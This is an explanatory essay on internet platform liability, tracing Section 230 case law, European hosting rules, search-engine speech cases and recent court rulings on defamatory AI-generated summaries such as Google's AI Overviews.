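Since February 1996, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act has protected websites and internet providers in the United States from most claims over what their users post, even if they have read a post and decided to keep it. If Dennis Erlich had lied about someone instead of copying Hubbard, and had done so two years later, it would not have mattered when Netcom learned of his posts. The statute does not protect against copyright claims, so Napster could not rely on it.

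### CompuServe and Prodigy

CompuServe, an early online service, carried a newsletter about broadcast journalism called Rumorville. The publisher loaded each issue onto CompuServe's computers, and subscribers could read it before anyone at CompuServe had seen it. The makers of a rival product, Skuttlebut, sued over statements in Rumorville, including one that called Skuttlebut a "new start-up scam".

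Judge Leisure ruled for CompuServe in *Cubby, Inc. v. CompuServe Inc.* (1991). He wrote that CompuServe had no more editorial control over Rumorville than "a public library, book store, or newsstand" (quoted by the Digital Media Law Project). It would be liable only if it knew or had reason to know of the statements, and the plaintiffs had no evidence that it did. The ruling treated CompuServe as a distributor, which is less protected from liability than a telephone company.

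Its competitor Prodigy sold itself as a service for families, with content guidelines, software that scanned for offensive words and "Board Leaders" who could delete messages. In October 1994 an unknown user wrote on its Money Talk board that Stratton Oakmont, a Long Island brokerage firm, had committed fraud. Stratton Oakmont sued for $200 million. In May 1995 a New York trial judge held that Prodigy was the publisher of the posts. According to RCFP's *Judge clears way for libel suit in cyberspace*, he reasoned that a company that monitored its boards was not merely a conduit. His opinion, reproduced in Issues in Internet Law, blamed Prodigy's "conscious choice, to gain the benefits of editorial control". He assumed that customers would pay enough extra for a moderated service to cover the added risk, so he was not worried that other services would stop moderating.

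The posts were close to the truth. The firm's founder, Jordan Belfort, later pleaded guilty to fraud. RCFP's *Broker drops suit against Prodigy over anonymous statements* (1995) reports that Stratton Oakmont dropped the suit in late October 1995 after Prodigy said it was sorry if the posts had caused harm, and that the firm agreed not to oppose Prodigy's request to overturn the ruling. The judge refused the request.

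Together the two rulings meant that a website could increase its liability by moderating. Prodigy tried to remove the worst of roughly 60,000 messages a day and was liable for every one it missed, while CompuServe checked nothing and was liable only for what it knew about. Neither ruling bound other courts, but a cautious lawyer would have advised a new website not to moderate at all.

### Twenty-six words

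Two members of the House of Representatives, Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden, drafted a response, Section 230, while Congress was debating how to keep indecent material away from children online. Its central sentence is 26 words long, according to SiliconANGLE's *Internet under fire* (2026). Under the official text on govinfo, courts may not treat a "provider or user of an interactive computer service" as "the publisher or speaker" of information that comes from "another information content provider". Such services include nearly every website, app and internet provider. An information content provider is anyone "responsible, in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information, so the person who wrote a post remains liable for it.

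According to doc.surf's *Section 230*, a second provision protects companies from liability when they act in good faith to remove material they consider obscene, violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable", even if the Constitution protects that material.

In Section 230, Congress told courts not to treat websites as the publishers of other people's words, whether or not they in fact publish them, because it wanted websites to moderate. This reasoning differs from that of the telegraph cases because it does not depend on the website being a conduit. Western Union had to take every telegram, but a website can refuse posts, delete them, rearrange them and correct their spelling without losing Section 230's protection. A newspaper can be liable as a publisher if it prints a reader's libelous letter, but Section 230 protects it if the reader posts the same words in the comments on its website.

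Section 230 has exceptions for federal crimes, intellectual property and, since 2018, some claims about sex trafficking, but it protects websites from most other claims over users' posts. *HR 117* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, says the statute has allowed search engines and social media to flourish but has also shielded companies in cases "that shock the conscience".

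### What happened when AOL knew

In the first major appeal, both sides agreed that Section 230 had overturned the Prodigy ruling but disagreed about whether the CompuServe rule had survived.

On April 25, 1995, six days after the Oklahoma City bombing, someone posted an advertisement on an America Online (AOL) bulletin board for T-shirts with tasteless slogans about the attack. It told buyers to call "Ken" at a Seattle number that belonged to Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with the shirts. He couldn't change his number because he ran a business from home. AOL deleted the post after he complained, but new ones appeared, and within days he was getting an abusive call about every two minutes. A radio station in Oklahoma City read the first post on air and urged listeners to call. Zeran never identified the person responsible.

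Zeran sued AOL for removing the posts too slowly and refusing to print a retraction. He argued that Congress had protected websites only from strict liability as publishers, so a website that had been notified of a defamatory post was still liable as a distributor. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), Chief Judge Wilkinson of the Fourth Circuit disagreed. He reasoned that distributors are liable for defamation only because distributing a libel is a way of publishing it. He wrote that notice "surely cannot transform one from an original publisher to a distributor" (quoted in Hudson, 2009, *Zeran v. America Online, Inc.*).

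Wilkinson also thought that liability after notice would defeat the purpose of the statute. A service with millions of users would have to investigate every complaint quickly. Since it would risk a lawsuit only by keeping a post, it would delete nearly anything that someone complained about. It would also have a reason not to moderate, because moderators who read posts would give it the knowledge that made it liable. Napster's co-founder later saw a similar reason to avoid learning users' names.

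FindLaw's *Zeran v. AOL* argues that the Fourth Circuit was wrong because Congress used only the word "publisher", although defamation law had long distinguished publishers from distributors. FindLaw also calls it ironic that the court saw a broad free-speech purpose in a law meant to encourage the screening of adult material. Justice Thomas made a similar case in 2020, when the Supreme Court declined to hear another Section 230 dispute. He added that elsewhere in the same act, Congress had imposed liability for knowingly distributing certain material.

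The critics better explain what Congress was trying to fix, since the sponsors objected to the Prodigy decision but not to the CompuServe one. Wilkinson was right, however, that the reading Zeran argued for would have preserved part of the dilemma, because a company that moderates more also learns more about what its users post.

Other courts followed *Zeran*, and the Supreme Court declined to review it in June 1998. That year a federal court in Washington protected AOL from a suit over a gossip column by Matt Drudge, although AOL paid Drudge $3,000 a month for the column and could edit it. The judge made clear that he would have preferred to hold AOL liable. Copyright owners had an easier time, because under the 1998 copyright statute a website that hosts users' material generally keeps its safe harbor from liability only if it removes a copy after a proper notice.

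### Helping to make the post illegal

A website loses the protection of Section 230 if it helped create the illegal content. Roommates.com matched people who had a spare room with people who needed one. Before using the site, subscribers had to use menus to state their sex, their sexual orientation, whether they had children and what they wanted in a roommate. Fair housing groups sued, arguing that the questions and the matching system discriminated illegally.

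In 2008 the full Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not protect Roommates.com for the questions it wrote and required subscribers to answer, or for the searches that used those answers. A website helps develop unlawful content, Judge Alex Kozinski wrote for the court, if it "contributes materially to the alleged illegality". Section 230 did protect the site for what subscribers wrote in an open comment box, because the site had not asked for anything discriminatory there.

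Kozinski's example was a message saying that someone "did not steal the artwork". A website that trims the message for length is protected, but one that deletes the word "not" makes an innocent message libelous and is responsible for the result. Under this test, protection depends on who supplied the part of the content that breaks the law.

Roommates.com lost its Section 230 protection but still won the case in 2012, when the Ninth Circuit decided that the housing discrimination laws did not apply to choosing a roommate.

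### Suing the maker

Section 230 also applies only if the claim treats the company as a publisher or speaker, so plaintiffs can avoid it by suing over something else the company did.

In 2017 three young men died in Wisconsin when their car, which had reached 123 miles per hour, ran off the road and hit a tree. Shortly before the crash, one of them had opened Snapchat's Speed Filter, which let users put their current speed on a photo or video. The parents of two of the men sued Snap, the app's maker, alleging that many users believed Snapchat would reward them for passing 100 miles per hour and that Snap knew this.

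The trial court dismissed the suit under Section 230, but in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) the Ninth Circuit revived it because the parents were suing Snap as the designer of a dangerous product. Snap could have made the product safer without changing or removing any user's post, and it had built the filter itself. The court did not decide whether the filter had caused the crash.

This reasoning was easy to apply to a speedometer but is harder to apply to a feature that only selects and arranges other people's posts.

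### Recommendations

In November 2015, Islamic State gunmen killed Nohemi Gonzalez, an American student, in Paris. Her family sued Google because YouTube had recommended the group's videos. The Supreme Court took the case to decide whether Section 230 covers recommendations, but it left the question unanswered in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023). That day it also unanimously rejected a claim in *Twitter v. Taamneh* that social media companies had aided an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub, and it thought the Gonzalez family's claim failed for the same reason. Justice Thomas described the recommendation algorithms as "agnostic as to the nature of the content", since they matched any video with any user likely to watch it. He compared the platforms to cell phones and email, which criminals also use.

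A year later, the platforms described themselves differently to the Supreme Court, arguing that choosing which posts to show was their own speech. They were challenging Florida and Texas laws that restricted large platforms' power to remove or demote posts. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Court sent both cases back to the lower courts, but Justice Kagan's majority opinion largely accepted the platforms' argument for feeds such as Facebook's. She reasoned that a platform that compiles other people's posts according to its own standards is speaking, much as a newspaper does when it selects articles. She left open whether this is true of a feed that responds only to how users behave.

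The platforms' victory in *Moody* then helped a plaintiff sue TikTok. Nylah Anderson, a ten-year-old in Pennsylvania, died in 2021 while attempting a "Blackout Challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out. TikTok's For You Page, a feed that an algorithm assembles for each user, had shown her a video of it. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, let her mother's suit proceed. It reasoned that if a curated feed is the platform's own speech, as in *Moody*, it is not information provided by "another". The court suggested that TikTok might have been protected if Nylah had searched for the video.

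The argument has a serious flaw. Publishers choose and arrange other people's words, so nearly every choice they make is expressive in this sense, including Prodigy's rules against offensive messages. If a company loses its protection by making such choices, the rule of the Prodigy case has returned, and Congress wrote Section 230 to get rid of it. TikTok's feed may also be the kind on which *Moody* did not rule. Judge Matey, who wrote separately, gave a better reason for the result. He would have read Section 230 as leaving a company liable for videos it knows are dangerous and still recommends to children. He rejected *Zeran*, and his reading does not depend on *Moody*.

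In February 2025 the Fourth Circuit reached the opposite result from the Third. A white supremacist had murdered a pastor in a Charleston church in 2015, and the pastor's daughter argued that Facebook's algorithm had helped radicalize the killer. The court held that ranking posts is part of publishing them, and that Section 230 barred her claim.

### Addictive design on trial

Thousands of young people, parents, school districts and states have sued social media companies in the past few years, and most base their cases on the reasoning in *Lemmon*. They complain about features such as endless scrolling and notifications, which they say the companies designed to keep children on the apps. The New Mexico Department of Justice says its complaint "deliberately did not sue Meta as a publisher".

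This approach succeeded at trial on March 25, 2026, when a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, negligent toward a woman who had used their apps compulsively since childhood. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta to pay 70 percent, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict* (2026) reports that the trial judge refused in June to overturn the verdict and that both companies had appealed by mid-July.

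A New Mexico jury found that Meta had violated a consumer protection law 75,000 times and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, or $375 million. In August the judge decided the rest of the case without a jury. He found that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance and ordered a $567 million fund to deal with the harm, according to Tech Policy Press' *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund*. He also limited users under 18 in New Mexico to 90 hours a month. Meta said it would appeal, according to PBS News' *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*.

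Appeals courts have also ruled against Meta. In April the highest court in Massachusetts held that Section 230 did not bar the state's suit over Instagram, because the alleged harm came from the platform's design and not from users' posts, according to Law360's *Massachusetts High Court Rejects Section 230 Defense* (2026). On August 10 the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, dismissed Meta's pretrial appeal in the federal cases. In *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), Judge Nguyen held that Section 230 is a defense to liability, not a right to avoid being sued. Companies sued in federal court in those states therefore have to wait until the end of a case to appeal a judge's refusal to dismiss it under Section 230.

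Masnick and Beadon argue in *section 230*, a collection of posts on the technology site Techdirt, that this removed the statute's main benefit, which was to end weak cases early and cheaply. That overstates the loss, since trial judges can still dismiss a case at the outset. But if a judge wrongly lets a case go forward, a small website can now face years of litigation that most websites, unlike Meta, can't afford.

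Sixteen days after that ruling, and a week into a trial in Oakland, California, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states. Its 2025 revenue was $201 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). Meta also agreed to cap children's daily use and to stop sending them notifications during school hours. Four companies had earlier paid a Kentucky school district about $27 million (Miami Herald, *Social media companies pay $27 million to settle Kentucky school district's lawsuit*). Another trial, against Meta and Snap, began in Los Angeles on October 28 (BNN Bloomberg, 2026, *Meta, Snap head to trial in another case about social media’s harms*).

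The settlements are not rulings on Section 230, and both big judgments against Meta face appeals. The companies' best argument will be that design and content are hard to separate. Endless scrolling through an empty feed would not hold anyone's attention, so at least some of the harm comes from what other people post. Meta's deal with the states also deals with content, through controls on material about eating disorders and self-harm, and the New Mexico judge based his nuisance finding partly on child sexual exploitation, which other users commit. The plaintiffs' case is strongest against features like school-hour notifications, which Meta could drop without removing any post.

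### Proposals to repeal it

Section 230 is also under pressure from Congress. Senators Lindsey Graham, a Republican, and Dick Durbin, a Democrat, are leading the latest Senate effort to repeal it, along with eight colleagues, according to Public Knowledge's *Section 230 Is Way More Than Just a Social Media Liability Shield* (2026). Public Knowledge is an advocacy group that defends the statute, as does Inserra (2026) in *The Future of Online Expression and Innovation Depends on Robust Section 230*, a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute. Section 230 was still law in late November 2026, when Fight for the Future's *Bad Internet Bills* was urging people to call Congress and oppose attempts to "sunset" it, or set a date for it to expire.

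Repealing Section 230 would probably change cases like the social media trials less than either side expects, since juries have already found companies liable despite it. Repeal would not help families like Gonzalez's either, because their claim failed under *Taamneh*, which did not rely on Section 230. The largest effect would be on defamation, where courts would have to choose again between the CompuServe and Prodigy rulings, and someone in Zeran's position could sue a website that ignored a complaint.

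### The European rule

European Union law does use the word "conduit". The Digital Services Act, which has applied to all online services since February 2024, took its main categories from a 2000 directive. One of them, the "mere conduit", covers services that transmit other people's information or provide access to a network. Such a service is not liable for that information if it meets conditions nearly identical to those of the American copyright safe harbor for carriers, which Napster failed to qualify for.

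Websites that store users' posts belong to a different category, hosting, which has weaker protection. A host is not liable for illegal content it doesn't know about, but it must act quickly once it finds out. Zeran wanted a similar rule.

A host can also lose protection through its own involvement. The cosmetics company L'Oréal sued eBay over unauthorized sales of its products, and in 2011 the EU's Court of Justice held that a marketplace cannot use the exemption if it plays an "active role" that gives it knowledge of, or control over, the listings. Helping sellers present or promote their offers could be enough. This resembles the Prodigy ruling, but to avoid the same dilemma, the Digital Services Act provides that a company doesn't lose protection merely because it searches for illegal content in good faith. The Court of Justice has been more lenient about algorithms than the Third Circuit,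 holding in 2021 that YouTube's automatic recommendations did not show that the company knew about particular illegal videos.

In December 2025 the Court of Justice decided a case much like Zeran's. Someone placed an advertisement on a Romanian marketplace that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. The site removed it less than an hour after she complained, but other sites had already copied it. The court held that the operator was itself responsible under data protection law for the personal information in the advertisement. The operator should have checked before publication whether the person placing such an advertisement was the person described in it, and the hosting exemption did not excuse the failure. In the United States, Section 230 would almost certainly have protected the site even if it had ignored her complaint.

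Victims in Europe can therefore get help from a website when they can't find the person who posted. But a cautious website will also remove some lawful posts, as Wilkinson predicted.

### Does Section 230 cover text that an AI writes?

Section 230 protects a company only for information that someone else provided, and it is unclear whether a chatbot's sentences qualify. During the argument in *Gonzalez* in February 2023, Justice Gorsuch suggested that an AI system that writes poetry or polemics does more than pick or digest other people's content, and that its output "is not protected", though he was only assuming this. Cox and Wyden, who wrote the statute, both said that year that it does not cover what a program like ChatGPT creates. None of these remarks binds a court, and courts give little weight to sponsors' views of a law they passed 27 years earlier. In June 2023, Senators Josh Hawley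 and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to exclude generative AI from Section 230, evidently because they thought the answer uncertain, but Congress did not pass it.

The statute's text supports Cox and Wyden, since a company is an information content provider if it is responsible even "in part" for developing the information. An AI company can reply that the user asked for the answer and that the model learned its sentences from other people's writing. The Munich court rejected a similar argument about song lyrics, though under German copyright law. The reply is also weak because a human reporter who learns from other people's writing and answers an editor's request is still the author of the article.

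Lower courts have reached different results on whether Section 230 covers AI tools that handle users' content, according to *The Pipe, Not the Posts*, a note by the law firm Crowell. In *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), a federal court in California held that a platform did not lose Section 230 protection by using generative AI to moderate posts. In *Forrest v. Meta* (2024) and *Bouck v. Meta* (2026), the same court indicated that the statute might not cover generative AI that improves or rewrites advertisements. Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining billionaire, had sued over fraudulent Facebook advertisements that used his likeness.

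Companies sued over what their chatbots say have not always invoked Section 230. OpenAI won a Georgia defamation case in 2025 without relying on it, and the maker of Character.AI, in an early suit over a teenager's death, argued instead that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

Kozinski's test from the *Roommates.com* case gives a workable answer for most AI text. If a user types a false accusation and asks the model to fix the grammar, the user supplied the illegal part, and the company should be protected. If the user asks an innocent question about a real person and the model invents a crime, nobody else provided the accusation, and Section 230 should not apply. Summaries of news articles fall between these cases. The company has a fair claim to protection if the summary repeats an error in the article, but not if the article called someone a suspect and the summary says they were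 convicted.

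## Does a search engine speak or only point to what others say?

Search companies have given both answers. When someone sues them over a defamatory page in the results, they describe an automatic index that points to what other people have published. When a website sues them over its ranking, they say that the ranking is their own opinion and that the First Amendment protects it. (About its self-driving cars Google has argued something different again, that the software itself is the driver.)

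A search engine can both speak and point to what others say. A librarian who recommends a book as relevant to a question expresses an opinion without adopting what the book says. But search engines now also quote pages, suggest searches and generate summaries, and judges have had to decide how much of each is the company's own speech.

### Rankings as opinions

In 2002 Search King, an Oklahoma company, started a business that placed paid links on websites with a high PageRank, Google's score for a page's importance. Google then cut the PageRank of Search King's website from 8 to 4 out of 10 and removed the new business's score. Search King sued for interference with its contracts.

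In *Search King v. Google* (2003), a federal judge in Oklahoma assumed that Google had deliberately lowered Search King's PageRank but still dismissed the case. Search King argued that a PageRank was a fact because a patented mathematical formula produced it. The judge replied that the formula might be objective, but the result was an opinion about a website's significance that nobody could prove false.

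A federal judge in New York went further in *Zhang v. Baidu* (2014). Eight New Yorkers who wrote about democracy in China alleged that Baidu, the Chinese search company, kept their work out of its American results for political reasons. The judge compared Baidu to a newspaper editor choosing which stories to run and held that the First Amendment barred the suit. It made no difference that software assembled the results, he reasoned, because the algorithms "inherently incorporate the search engine company engineers' judgments" (quoted in *First Amendment Protections for Internet Company AI Speech*, a note by the law firm Bean Kinney).

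The plaintiffs helped Baidu's defense by accusing it of suppressing their views on purpose, which is an editorial choice. The judge left open whether a search engine that works as a passive conduit would have the same protection. In 2017 a federal court in Florida accepted the comparison with an editor when it ruled for Google against e-ventures Worldwide, whose websites Google had removed from its results as spam.

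### An adviser to the user

In the Laboratorium's *Speech Engines Goes Gold* (2014), a post about his own law review article, the law professor James Grimmelmann proposes treating a search engine as an adviser to the person searching. He rejects describing it as either a conduit or an editor. The conduit description benefits websites, because a conduit should not favor one of them over another. Calling the search engine an editor benefits the company, which can then rank pages however it likes.

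Grimmelmann thinks dishonesty is a good reason to regulate search engines, but disagreement about the right results is not, because people want different things from the same search. A search engine misleads its users if it deliberately gives them results it considers worse than others it could have shown. Under his test, Google could lower Search King's score if it honestly thought that paid links were distorting its ratings, but it could not bury a page it considered useful just to hurt a competitor. Comparing Google to an editor does not distinguish these two cases. The test would be hard to apply because a plaintiff would need evidence of what the company really thought, and software produces most rankings without anyone forming a view of the particular page.

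The theory also concerns what a search engine owes its users. A person whom a search result defames is usually someone else.

### Links

American courts rarely decide whether a search engine publishes the pages it finds, because Section 230 protects it either way. The leading cases come from other countries.

George Defteros, a Melbourne lawyer, had represented people involved in the city's gangland killings. Prosecutors charged him with conspiracy to murder in 2004 and dropped the case the next year. In early 2016 he discovered that a Google search for his name led to a 2004 article about him in *The Age*, a Melbourne newspaper. He asked Google to remove the result, and Google refused. The trial judge found that the article defamed him and that Google had published it, and awarded him A$40,000. Nobody suggested the search result itself was defamatory.

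The trial judge and the first appeal court reasoned that the search result was instrumental in bringing the article to readers. According to the High Court of Australia's own summary of *Google LLC v Defteros* (2022), the majority found that a link only makes it easier to reach an article, and that Google had not published this one because it had taken no part in writing or distributing it. Chief Justice Kiefel and Justice Gleeson called a hyperlink "merely a tool" for navigating to another page. The Supreme Court of Canada had reached a similar view in *Crookes v. Newton* (2011), which concerned links on an ordinary website.

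The vote was five to two, but the five justices wrote three sets of reasons and did not excuse every link. Justice Gageler thought that providing a link could amount to taking part in the publication if the words around it enticed the reader to follow it. The majority also left open how to treat sponsored links. Google is harder to describe as neutral about a page when an advertiser pays it to display the link.

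Justices Keane and Gordon, dissenting, thought that Google had participated. It had built a business on identifying pages and bringing readers to them, and it kept bringing readers to the article about Defteros after he complained. A 2021 High Court decision supported the dissenters. It held that newspapers had published the comments that strangers left on their Facebook pages, because the newspapers had encouraged people to comment.

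The majority's distinction is defensible, because the newspapers had set up the pages where those comments appeared, whereas *The Age* would have published its article even if Google had never existed. Defteros could also have sued *The Age*, which is legally responsible for its own article.

### Snippets

Below most links, a search engine displays a few words from the linked page, usually called a snippet. Someone else wrote the words, but the search company's software selects them and shows them on the company's own page.

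A training company sued Google in England over a search snippet that repeated a forum post calling one of the company's courses a scam. In *Metropolitan International Schools v. Designtechnica* (2009), Justice Eady held that Google was not the snippet's publisher, because no person at Google had chosen the words and Google had merely "played the role of a facilitator".

Janice Duffy, a researcher in Adelaide, persuaded the courts of South Australia that Google could be liable for its search results. Users of Ripoff Report, an American complaints website, had accused her of stalking psychics. Google searches for her name returned extracts from those posts, and autocomplete suggested adding "psychic stalker". Duffy asked Google to remove the material. In 2015 the state's Supreme Court held Google liable, and it later awarded her A$100,000. Her win was upheld on appeal in 2017. Google was not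 liable for what its software displayed before she complained, but it became liable when it failed to remove the extracts within a reasonable time afterward.

The South Australian judges had also held Google responsible for the Ripoff Report pages its results linked to, which is hard to reconcile with *Defteros*. Their ruling on the snippets is easier to reconcile, because a person could read the accusation on Google's page without clicking anything.

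A snippet can also create an accusation that no page contains. A Google search for Colin O'Kroley's name produced a line that joined "indecency with a child," from one court case, to the title of an unrelated case he had brought, because Google's software had removed the text between them. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), the Sixth Circuit rejected his suit against Google under Section 230, reasoning that Google had only made automated edits to someone else's words. The linked page was accurate, so O'Kroley had no claim against its publisher either.

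### Suggestions

Autocomplete proposes words to complete a search as someone types, based largely on what other people have searched for, rather than quoting a page. The founder of a German company that sold food supplements and cosmetics found that when people typed his name, Google suggested adding "Scientology" and "fraud". He said that he had no connection with Scientology and that nobody had ever investigated him for fraud.

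In May 2013 Germany's Federal Court of Justice overturned two Cologne courts' rulings for Google. It held that Google was in principle responsible for its search suggestions because its own program processed users' searches and formed new combinations of words, rather than simply passing on what users had typed. A reader could take the combination of a name and "fraud" to mean that the two were actually connected. However, Google did not have to check suggestions in advance and was liable only if it failed to act after learning of a violation.

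In 2018 the same court protected ordinary search results more strongly. A search company has to act on a complaint about a linked page only if the complaint shows a violation that is obvious at first glance. The judges reasoned that a search company has no contact with the people who write the pages and usually can't investigate them. They also said that nobody could use the internet sensibly without search engines, and that a general duty to check pages would threaten their existence.

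German law therefore treated a suggestion as Google's own words but did not hold Google responsible until it learned of the problem. A search company's responsibility had increased as its software contributed more, from links to snippets to suggestions, but no court in these cases expected the company to get the words right the first time.

### Searches for a person's name

Data protection law departs from this pattern. In 1998 the Spanish newspaper *La Vanguardia* printed two short notices of an auction to recover Mario Costeja González's social security debts. More than a decade later, a Google search for his name still led to the notices, although he had long since resolved the matter. He complained to Spain's data protection agency, which let the newspaper keep the notices but ordered Google to remove the links.

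In *Google Spain* (2014), the EU Court of Justice held that a search company is responsible for the personal data its engine processes, because it decides why and how to process that data. Google had argued that its software handled everything on the web without distinguishing personal data from other information, and that it had no control over the content of other people's pages. The court's adviser, Advocate General Jääskinen, had broadly agreed with Google. Under the ruling, a person can have links removed from the results for their name if the information is inadequate, irrelevant or out of date, unless the public has a strong enough interest in finding it.

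The page itself can lawfully stay online. The court was concerned with the list of results, which gives anyone who searches a person's name a "structured overview" of that person's life that would otherwise be very hard to put together. Google was therefore held responsible for a set of bare links, though the Australian majority later said that such links did not make it a publisher. The cases differ because they concern different wrongful acts. Defamation depends on who communicated the accusation, while data protection law also covers collecting and arranging true information about someone, which Google undoubtedly does.

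### A summary that began with "Yes"

Since 2024, Google has displayed AI Overviews above many of its results. A generative AI model writes each overview, which answers the search in a few paragraphs with links to web pages beside them.

In January 2026, Google produced two overviews in response to searches for Verlagshaus24, a German publisher's online shop, together with the German word for "scam". Google's autocomplete suggested adding the word. Both overviews began with "Yes", and one described the publisher as known for dubious business practices. The overviews listed features of the supposed scam, such as luring customers into subscriptions they had not knowingly bought, and included advice on what to do. The first source Google cited was a law firm's warning about other companies. The warning did not mention the publisher or its subsidiary, which produces books and magazines about technology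 and history.

The two companies complained to Google on February 2. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and directed them to an online form, which they filled in. On February 10 a similar overview still appeared, and two weeks later Google asked for more information. The companies went to Munich's regional court, which had ruled against OpenAI over song lyrics the previous November.

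German law distinguishes a direct interferer, who causes the harm through their own conduct, from an indirect one, who contributes to someone else's. Google argued that it was at most an indirect interferer because it automatically displayed other people's information. It added that the complaints had not shown an obvious violation, because it could not know whether the publishers were connected to the other companies.

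In LG München I (2026), decided on May 28, the judges held that Google was a direct interferer because the overviews were its own content. They gave three main reasons:

- The software had summarized and evaluated the results in its own words and under its own headings. Only Google could influence the algorithms behind them.
- The overviews contained claims that appeared in none of the linked pages, including the supposed connection with the other companies and frequent changes of name. The judges gave this the most weight.
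- Under the rule for ordinary search results, the publishers might have had no remedy. They could not sue the owners of the linked pages, who had never made the accusations, and Google would have had to act only if the falsehood was obvious.

The argument about remedies is the most persuasive. Defteros could complain about a newspaper article, and Duffy knew where the accusations had come from, even though an American website was hard to sue. When software creates an accusation by combining accurate pages, the search company is the only possible defendant. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) describes an Australian example. A newspaper story about the disappearance of a three-year-old girl in 1970 credited its illustrator and contained nothing false about that person, but Google's AI summary identified the illustrator as the alleged murderer.

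The judges also rejected applying to overviews the practical arguments that had protected ordinary search. People need links to navigate the internet but can manage without overviews. Google can't verify everything on other people's pages, but it can compare its own summary with the pages the summary relies on, without contacting anyone. It had not done this even after the publishers complained.

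### Can users check the links?

At the hearing, Google argued that sensible users know not to trust AI text blindly and can check it by clicking the links. The judges agreed that users could do this, but held that a speaker is still liable for a false statement that the listener could have disproved. German courts already apply this rule when people read only the headlines on a newspaper's front page. If a headline makes sense by itself and is false, an accurate article inside is no defense. The overviews, too, were complete answers with no sign that they might be unreliable. The judges added that overviews would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link.

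Google seems to want the benefit of both positions, since it offers the overview as a way to avoid opening the pages but then relies on users to open them.

The court issued a preliminary injunction forbidding Google to repeat eight kinds of claim about the publisher and seven about its subsidiary. Each violation can cost up to €250,000. The injunction is not limited to Germany. Google also has to pay 80 percent of the court costs. Google had already stopped showing the two overviews, but the court issued the injunction anyway because the software might generate the same claims again.

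The publishers lost on two points. One overview had linked them to a debt collection agency. The judges did not think that working with such an agency was damaging enough to require Google to prove the claim, and the publishers had not disproved it. The publishers also lost on a claim that did not appear in either overview, though a reader might have inferred it.

The ruling is narrower than its language suggests. The judges left open whether Google has to check an overview before anyone complains, because the publishers had complained. They also did not need to find Google at fault, since German law does not require fault for an order to stop and the publishers did not ask for damages.

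The court's treatment of free speech contrasts with that in *Zhang*. It classified the accusation of dubious practices as an opinion, which German law normally protects generously. But it gave little weight to Google's interest in expressing this opinion, because an algorithm had produced it and nobody at Google held it. Google was therefore responsible for the opinion but got little of the protection a speaker would get. There is some justification for this, because a company can be answerable for harm it didn't intend, whereas opinions are protected mainly because someone holds them or wants to express them. A court that took this view of rankings would have found it harder to rule for Google against Search King.

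Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, a comment on Oxford University's law blog, describes the falsehood as ordinary and the theory of liability as unusual. A Frankfurt court had already accepted in September 2025 that a false overview could be unlawful, but it dismissed the complaint because the overview at issue was not false, according to the marketing news site PPC Land.

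### A different answer in Berlin

Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court ruled for a search company in a case about similar technology. A perfume distributor had sued because the company's AI answers listed cheap imitations of its brands when users asked for them. In LG Berlin II (2026), the judges rejected the trademark claim, holding that the company had not used the brand names itself. It had no decisive influence on what the answers contained, because that depended on which web pages matched the search. The judges also thought a reasonably attentive user would recognize the answers as a new format for search results and would not expect the company to write content of its own.

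The two courts answered different legal questions. A company infringes a trademark only if it uses the mark in its own commercial communication, and a search engine that lists imitations of a perfume is not obviously advertising them. The distributor had also made clear that it was not complaining about a failure to act after notice. The Berlin dispute did not depend on invented facts, which had counted most heavily against Google in Munich.

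The courts disagree about what readers understand and who controls the text. The Berlin judges are right that the company did not choose the imitations, but it chose a system that turns web pages into new sentences. When those sentences contain something that the pages do not, the pages cannot have determined the content.

Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026) reported on June 12 that Google would appeal the Munich decision. Google told The Decoder that the case concerned "specific and narrow errors" and not the basic way its overviews work (*Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable*). The Decoder expects Google to cite the Berlin ruling. Nobody has yet reported a decision on the appeal. Under German procedure, an appeal over a preliminary injunction can go no further than the higher regional court, so the Federal Court of Justice could rule on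 AI Overviews only if a party brought full proceedings.

### American suits over invented facts

Mark Walters, a radio host who campaigns for gun rights, brought the best-known American case. In 2023 Frederick Riehl, the editor of a gun website, asked ChatGPT to summarize a legal complaint, and the summary included an accusation that Walters had embezzled money from a gun rights group. The complaint had nothing to do with Walters. Riehl soon established that the accusation was false and never published it.

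In May 2025, a Georgia state court ruled for OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI*. It held that no reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have taken the answer as fact, because ChatGPT had warned him that it could not open the document and OpenAI's terms warned users about errors. The court also found that Walters had not shown negligence by OpenAI, let alone the knowing or reckless falsehood that a public figure must prove, and that he had no damages to recover because the only person who read the accusation did not believe it.

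Warnings therefore helped OpenAI in Georgia, but the reader's ability to check did not help Google in Munich. The facts partly explain the difference, because Riehl knew that something was wrong, while a person searching for a shop gets a confident answer without having asked for a chatbot. The law also explains part of it, because Walters sought damages and had to prove fault.

Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, has a stronger case than Walters. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*, its sales staff noticed in late 2024 that customers were canceling contracts. Former customers said they had learned from Google that the company had settled a lawsuit by the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. No such lawsuit existed. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era*, a law firm's overview, reports that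 Wolf River alleges that Google's AI invented the claim and that the cited sources did not support it. Wolf River is seeking more than $100 million.

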